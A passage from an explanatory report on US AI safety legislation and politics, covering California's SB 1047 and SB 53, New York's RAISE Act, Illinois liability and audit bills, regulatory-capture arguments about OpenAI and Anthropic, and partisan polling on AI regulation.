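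The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes Meta's objection that the bill would require developers to meet standards that did not yet exist. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Outside the companies, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

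Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Wiener had made substantial concessions without gaining the company's full endorsement. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate national security risks. It also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Google had said the bill would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

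Because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, a company that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept selling in California would have had trouble escaping the law. Withholding a model from Californians was a more credible threat than moving. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release one of its models in the European Union. Wiener replied to such warnings that companies had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law, but had stayed.

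The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. It approved the final version by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opposition grew even though the amendments had mostly made the bill easier on companies, which suggests that the campaign against it persuaded some legislators.

### The veto

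Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" even to basic functions, without considering whether a company used a model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

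These reasons only partly match what the companies had said. Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. A law that also covered smaller models would have burdened more of the industry. Newsom had publicly warned legislators against overregulation in May, before the most intense lobbying. Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. The veto message alone is not enough to determine why he vetoed it.

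### SB 53: from liability to transparency

Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later is further evidence about why he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 also applies only to developers of the largest models, which was the feature he had criticised most clearly. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and might need another law. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its required shutdown capability and its yearly audits, all of which companies had resisted to some degree.

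SB 1047 and SB 53 differ mainly in what counts as breaking the law. If a developer published a weak safety plan and followed it, and a criminal then used its model for an attack that did $2 billion of damage, the attorney general could have argued under SB 1047 that the plan fell short of reasonable care and asked for a fine and damages. The same developer has probably complied with SB 53, as long as it told the truth and reported the incident. Victims could still sue under ordinary injury law, but SB 53 would give them no new standard to rely on.

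Anthropic had predicted this weakness in its August 2024 letter, warning that with transparency alone, companies could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It also asked for "harder incentives", such as stronger liability. SB 53 lacks these incentives, so on this point it is weaker than what a frontier developer had requested, but Anthropic still endorsed it.

Industry pressure probably contributed to the shift from liability to transparency. The industry had fought the liability rules above all, and Wiener needed a bill the governor would sign. Another plausible cause is the expert working group that Newsom convened after the veto. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds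 that change with the technology (National Law Review, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, 2025).

The report appears to have made SB 53 stricter. When Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, as the early title recorded in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* indicates. After the report came out, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and his office said the bill enacted the group's recommendations. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 but much stronger than the version Wiener first introduced.

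The group had some ties to the industry and to the earlier fight over SB 1047. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill and had co-founded an AI company in which Andreessen Horowitz invested. Li and Bommasani had also signed the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticised for leaving out authors' company ties. Still, the group recommended reporting duties that no state had yet imposed, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to please companies.

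Three smaller features of SB 53 have different explanations:

- **The reporting deadline.** SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, the same number Anthropic had requested in 2024. However, the European Union's AI Act also uses a 15-day limit for many incidents, so the source is undetermined.
- **Federal equivalence.** In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had made safety agreements with the federal government or signed the European code of practice. SB 53 lets a state office accept compliance with a comparable federal reporting rule. This is a much narrower version of OpenAI's idea, but the timing and subject make some influence probable.
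- **Audits.** The July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, and legislators removed them before the final vote. Audits are costly for companies and also hard to do well without agreed standards, so the cause is undetermined.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. Calvin said the subpoena demanded, among other things, private messages with California legislators about the bill. NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

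Jason Kwon, the OpenAI chief strategy officer who had signed its letter against SB 1047, said the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk. He also said the company had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

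The explanation accounts for questions about money and Musk better than for a request for messages about a state bill. A lawyer might have hoped to find evidence of coordination with Musk in those messages, and lawyers often ask for more than they need. But answering a broad subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit, whatever the subpoena's purpose. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

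The subpoenas had no visible effect on SB 53, which passed in September. They could still discourage small groups from sponsoring the next bill, but this effect would not show in a bill's text.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers adopt amendments, a common practice in New York. The main negotiation therefore took place between the governor and legislative leaders after the public votes. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

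MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that much of the RAISE Act's new text came from California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The original limits of $10 million and $30 million matched the 10% and 30% fines in SB 1047 for a model that cost $100 million to train.

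Under the new threshold, a start-up that spends $1 billion on training but has only $50 million in revenue is exempt from the final text's main duties. The June text would have classed it as a "large developer". The change favours young companies with rich investors, although their models may be as dangerous as those of companies that must comply.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act strengthened some provisions and left others unchanged. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, although California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to monitor compliance, with the power to write rules, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California had dropped its plans for a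 specialised regulator in 2024 after Anthropic objected.

It is less clear when outside audits were removed from the bill. MultiState reports that the final act omits the audits and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts, but DWT's December 2025 account still includes an audit. If legislators removed the audits before their June vote, the removal did not result from Hochul's negotiations.

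It is unclear why Hochul switched to California's wording. Companies had long asked states not to create a patchwork of rules, and Leading the Future had begun its campaign against the act's co-author, Alex Bores, the month before Hochul signed. But Hochul had other reasons to copy a law that California had already enacted. A matching law would be easier to defend and cheaper to comply with, and President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws eight days before she signed.

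Copying California's law explains why the bill lost its release ban and why the fine for a first violation was lowered, but not the $3 million limit for later violations. California has no separate limit for those, so the figure looks like a compromise. The governor's correspondence with companies in autumn 2025 would be the best evidence of who asked for what.

### A bill to limit liability

In April 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had gone further and testified in favour of a state bill that would protect developers from lawsuits, Illinois's SB 3444. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a catastrophe that its model helped to cause, such as one that killed or seriously injured 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. This protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

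OpenAI said the approach in Illinois's SB 3444 would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill would give developers a reason to publish safety reports, but it would also protect a developer that had been merely careless. Even a poor safety plan could help protect a company from liability after a disaster. Anthropic, whose 2024 proposal for California would have made a company with a poor plan more likely to be liable, opposed the Illinois bill.

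In May, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill that requires outside audits, instead of SB 3444. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted from a state law, but much weaker evidence that it could get it.

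## When AI companies ask to be regulated

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the Illinois liability bill, but both say they want binding rules for frontier models. Some critics think the leading developers want rules that smaller competitors will struggle to follow, while others think these developers want weak rules that will keep strong ones from passing.

### The charge that regulation protects the leaders

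The argument that safety rules serve the leading developers has four premises:

1. Safety rules have fixed costs, such as a compliance team, which a developer pays whatever its size.
2. Large developers bear these costs more easily because they have more revenue.
3. The leaders therefore gain more from weakened competition than they lose by complying.
4. They know this, and promote fear of AI to get rules that shut out smaller rivals and openly released models.

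The first two premises are usually true. The third depends on how legislators design the rule, and the fourth is the hardest to prove.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote about his fears of AI. Sacks said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. A leaked draft of President Trump's order against state AI laws used similar language the next month.

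According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Market Briefs quotes a statement in which Amodei defended "speaking honestly about risks and benefits." He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption is a better answer to the accusation of regulatory capture than the point about customers, which only partly answers it because a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor.

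Critics renewed the charge in September 2026, when the leaders of several frontier developers called for a slower AI race. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, accused the companies of wanting relief from antitrust law in order to "form a cartel". On the left, Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) suggested that how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money might explain the calls better than concern for safety did. If every developer slowed down, both companies could spend less without falling behind.

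### Raising rivals' costs

Asking for regulation can make commercial sense because a company can profit from a rise in its own costs if its competitors' costs rise by more, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leading developer's cost of serving each customer and $3 to a smaller rival's, and the market price then rises by $2. The leader earns $1 more per customer and may also win some of the rival's customers.

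This works only if the price rises. If customers can switch to a cheap model that the rule does not cover, such as one they can download from a Chinese developer, the leader has higher costs and gains nothing in return. A developer that wanted to profit this way would therefore also want restrictions on open models.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that a rule can favour the largest companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook, although the overall effect faded by the end of the year. American technology companies had lobbied to soften the law, so companies can benefit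 from regulation they did not want.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and people who stand to profit can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without competition from legal sellers. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and politicians could please both while talking only about morality.

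The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety advocates as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. The pattern also fits his own side, since some opponents of AI regulation sincerely worry about China or about government control of technology, while investors such as Andreessen would profit from lighter rules. The comparison fits a company like Anthropic less well, because its founders may be both sincerely afraid of AI and eager to sell it.

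### How the design of a rule changes who pays

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first without an exemption and then with one for developers whose revenue is below $500 million.

| Developer | Annual revenue | No exemption | With exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Growing | $625 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
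| Small | $20 million | 25% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the small developer's burden is 500 times as heavy as the large one's, and the accusation is plausible. With the exemption, only the large developer pays. A growing company must start paying when it crosses the threshold, but 0.8% of revenue is unlikely to stop a business that successful.

Even with an exemption based on size, a requirement to be able to shut down every copy of a model would rule out open release. A licensing rule can also delay releases. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has to wait three months for permission to release its only product loses $30 million, while an established developer can keep selling its previous model.

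Ball points out that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more developers as the technology advances, eventually including small ones. He would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, which SB 53 partly does through its revenue test.

### Three requests for regulation

The charge is easier to judge against particular proposals:

| Proposal | What the company could gain | What it could lose |
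|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's call for licensing, 2023 | A barrier to new competitors and a say in designing the new agency | The freedom to release models without permission |
| Anthropic's support for transparency laws, 2025 | Competitors held to practices it already followed | Fines for breaking its own safety plan, and goodwill in the White House |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, 2026 | One national rule, and no government veto over releases | Time and secrecy, through compulsory testing and audits |

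**Licensing.** On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Of the three proposals, this one best fits the charge, because newcomers would have needed permission to compete in building those models. But OpenAI said the following week that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits.

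OpenAI later dropped this position. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more competitors by then, so it should have wanted licences more if it had wanted them mainly to keep competitors out. But the Trump administration opposed licensing, so asking for it had become politically damaging. The reversal suggests that OpenAI had neither a firm plan to exclude rivals nor a firm belief that licences were necessary.

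Anthropic already published a safety plan when it endorsed the transparency law SB 53, so the law required little new of it. The law's main duties apply to competitors such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford to publish documents. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that it wanted to shut out start-ups.

Anthropic kept asking for regulation after Sacks's attack, and the rules it proposed became stricter. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Under the proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic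 was trying to lock in its dominance.

The threshold for testing gives those accusations some support. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that the testing would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The lower threshold would cover more developers unless legislators added a size exemption.

In September Anthropic also supported a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, which OpenAI and Google opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic had more to lose from this proposal than from SB 53, which it had also endorsed, because frequent outside evaluations would cost it money and expose its failures.

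OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that Congress turn the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their response.

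In a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" here means something closer to "advisory". The model can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, so the evaluation would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan thinks publication and the threat of lawsuits could be enough for most risks, but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

OpenAI anticipated the charge that it was protecting itself, and wrote that the rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that nobody can tell whether they would, because OpenAI's blueprint does not set the size threshold or say who would pay for compliance. Testing could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. OpenAI also wants to ban federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised evaluation. A start-up waiting for CAISI to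 evaluate its system could then sell it to the public but not to the government.

Some of the blueprint went against OpenAI's interests or its earlier positions. It opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, less than two months after the company's support for the Illinois liability bill became public. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disagreed with the White House, preferring that the civilian CAISI evaluate risks, a job the White House had given to the National Security Agency.

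It is too early to know whether OpenAI will keep this position. Its opposition in Massachusetts was not a clear reversal, because the blueprint called for yearly audits and for the federal government to lead technical assessments. But the company has not yet had to choose between a strict federal bill that might pass and no bill at all.

### The opposite charge: weak rules to prevent strong ones

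A company can also gain from a rule that does nothing to its rivals. Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $100 million. A weak law would cost $5 million and reduce the chance of the strict one to 10%:

Without the weak law: 40% × $100 million = $40 million

With the weak law: $5 million + (10% × $100 million) = $15 million

The developer can expect to save $25 million by asking to be regulated, and it looks responsible for doing so.

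John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied a voluntary version of this strategy, in which companies regulate themselves to prevent a law, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They found that American companies reduced their toxic emissions more where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely. In their model, preventing a law this way can leave both companies and the public better off, because the public gets some protection without the expense of a political fight. The strategy is harmful when that protection is much weaker than what the public would otherwise have won.

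The record in the states is consistent with this charge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. But modest bills may simply be easier to pass, so this pattern does not show that companies used them to defeat the strict ones.

OpenAI's public statements give the charge more support. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urged states to pass laws that mirror one another and warned against "policy creep". Lehane argued that extra provisions would confuse consumers and divert money from safety, especially at start-ups, but they would also cost OpenAI money. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this praise for state laws with the money that OpenAI's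 president gave to a super PAC that wants to override them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan Senate talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

A month later Anthropic faced the same accusation. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

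*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the obstacles the government would face in blocking a model under the bill. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The bill would also have overridden the three state frontier safety laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which has often been on Anthropic's side, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

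*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the company's reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal affairs team. Cimino said the bill did not include everything Anthropic wanted and took its risk threshold directly from California law. He argued that courts should guard against abuse of the power to stop a model, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws.

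The reply about the threshold is accurate but not very persuasive. California uses those numbers to decide which risks developers must plan for and report, while the draft used them to limit when the government could act. Cimino's concern about abuse is easier to defend, because the Commerce Department had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Hashim thinks this experience explains the bill. If so, Anthropic was protecting itself from the government more than from competitors or a stricter law.

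The bill did contain some strong provisions, including rules on developers' security that Hashim considers better than those in the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November, about six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a letter favouring five kinds of federal regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside the company.

Whether a weak law prevents a strong one depends largely on whether states and federal agencies can add to it. California's law did not stop Illinois from requiring audits the following year or Massachusetts from considering more frequent evaluations. A federal law that overrides state rules would prevent such additions. Anthropic's draft would have done this and also stopped the Commerce Department from raising standards for evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint would override state rules too, but it would let CAISI develop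 new standards. Khan warns that Congress might override state laws years before CAISI is ready to replace them.

### What a company's motive can tell us

A company's motives for supporting a rule do not determine whether the rule is good. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 still protected the ozone layer. Conversely, a developer that truly fears AI could propose a test that does not work. Legislators can judge many provisions directly by asking what they would prevent, what they would cost and who would pay.

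Motive matters more when legislators have to take a company's word for something. If OpenAI says that evaluations every four months would be impractical, few outsiders can check, and OpenAI would save money if legislators believed it. Anthropic's support for the same evaluations is more credible because it would have to pay for them. But a company risks little by supporting a strict rule that is unlikely to pass. Axios noted in June that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices was milder and had a better chance of becoming law. Altman's licensing proposal was also unlikely to become law when he made it.

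A large developer's interests also suggest which provisions to read most carefully: the size threshold, the deadline for government testing and the method of measuring danger. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan warns that whoever defines this measure also decides what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law could become "an industry regime" if companies shape the tests behind it.

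## Is AI safety a partisan issue?

A federal AI safety law would need votes from both parties, whichever companies support it. Most Democrats and most Republicans tell pollsters they want rules for AI, although Democrats want them somewhat more. The parties disagree much more about which leaders to trust with those rules, and each party's politicians disagree among themselves.

### Four meanings of polarisation

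People who call AI a polarised issue may mean any of four things:

- **A party gap in public opinion.** This is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans who hold a given view. If 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans want safety tests, the gap is 10 points, even though most people in both parties agree.
- **Divided votes among politicians.** Legislators can split along party lines over a bill that most voters in both parties support.
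- **Dislike of companies linked with the other party.** A Democrat may distrust OpenAI because its president gave money to a pro-Trump group, yet want the same safety tests as a Republican who admires the company.
- **Disagreement over who should regulate.** Two voters may both want strict rules, but one trusts the president to write them and the other would rather leave them to the states.

A single poll can show that the parties differ, but pollsters have to repeat the same question over time to show that the gap is growing.

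### How to read a party gap

In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. Among Democrats, 83% chose protecting the public, as did 77% of Republicans. The margin of error is 3 points either way for the whole sample and larger for each party, since fewer voters were polled in each.

Suppose the poll reached 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. When about 80% of a group that size give the same answer, the margin of error is about 4 points. The margin for the gap between the two groups is then:

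√(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points

The 6-point gap is barely larger than this margin, so the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to 12 points. A change in the gap from one such poll to another is even less certain, with a margin of about 8 points, because it depends on four groups instead of two.

A small gap in one poll is weak evidence of either disagreement or agreement between the parties. It is stronger evidence of disagreement if several pollsters find gaps in the same direction.

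### What the polls found

The polls in the table below come from organisations with different interests. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) is a university survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates for AI safety rules, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly ran the Fox News poll. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a single page of results with no sponsor listed.

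| Poll | Date and sample | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
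| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Navigator | October 2026, Americans | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |

In every poll, Democrats favoured safety or regulation more than Republicans did, but a majority of Republicans also favoured it. The gap between the parties was narrow when the question was about safety and wider when it was about government. Annenberg's question produced the widest gap, perhaps because it asked people to judge a government that Republicans were running. Many Republicans also prefer less regulation of business in general.

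Age divides people more than party does on some of these questions. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and older put protecting the public first, a gap of 22 points.

The public as a whole has grown more worried. Navigator found that 66% supported more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in October and found growing concern about the pace of AI (Park, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, 2026). In another October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

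### Where the wording matters

In Gallup's poll, 80% of adults chose to keep safety rules even if that meant slower AI development, while 9% chose faster development. But Gallup did not specify which rules, and its question combined AI safety with data security, so someone who worried only about stolen personal data could have given the same answer as someone who feared a catastrophe.

Support for AI regulation differs more between the parties when regulation could mean falling behind China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were clearly less supportive, though more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that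 AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping America's lead.

The wording of the AI Policy Institute's questions probably made regulation look more attractive. When the institute asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option placed all responsibility on users. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question about federal oversight, so wording seems to affect the size of the majority more than whether there is one.

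The institute also called party differences "negligible", based on gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions. It said the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. But the Miami Herald reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in the same poll supported a formal review of models before wide release, a 12-point gap. An advocacy group that wants votes from both parties has a reason to emphasise the questions on which they agree.

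### Trust depends on who is president

Party loyalty matters much more when pollsters ask about trust. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and show the share of each party with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
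| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |

In 2024 Republicans were more distrustful than Democrats by 16 points, but in 2026 Democrats were more distrustful by 13, a swing of 29 points. The 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so sampling error cannot plausibly explain so large a change. The obvious explanation is the change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

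Republicans and Democrats have, however, moved closer together in their concern about AI itself. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, compared with 59% and 46% two years earlier.

Naming a politician in a poll question can make the gap between Democrats and Republicans much wider. In the September poll, the parties differed by 7 points on whether safety was the priority, but 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue the center tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were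 75 or 76 points.

The parties also disagree about working with other countries. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The parties disagree less about state authority. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of all voters and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI altogether.

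Voters did not clearly favor either party on AI before the 2026 elections. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on the issue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42% of voters preferred Democrats on AI and 29% preferred Republicans. The remaining 29% saw no difference or gave no opinion.

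### Companies with a party reputation

The Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of 100 well-known companies (Washington Times, 2026). In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also become relatively more popular with Republicans. Anthropic, which entered the ratings in 2026, had a partisan gap of only 1 point.

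Ties to Trump plausibly explain the party split in the reputations of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, since each company or its leaders had given money to his causes. But Anthropic had fought publicly with the administration, and its reputation did not show the opposite split, perhaps because many people had no firm opinion of it. In Pew's February survey, 6% of adults said they used Anthropic's Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

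### What votes can show

Politicians were more divided than the public before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats:

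2022: 75 − 43 = 32 points

2023: 84 − 68 = 16 points

The gap halved in a year. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a likely reason, though the researchers could not rule out others. Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do.

Congress has held few votes on AI safety alone. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ban on state AI laws by 215 to 214, with no Democratic support, but the bill was mostly about taxes and health care. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have opposed the bill because of it. The Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it by 99 to 1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for more control over chip exports, also with support from both parties. None of these votes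 shows how the parties would divide over a full safety law with audits and penalties.

### Factions inside each party

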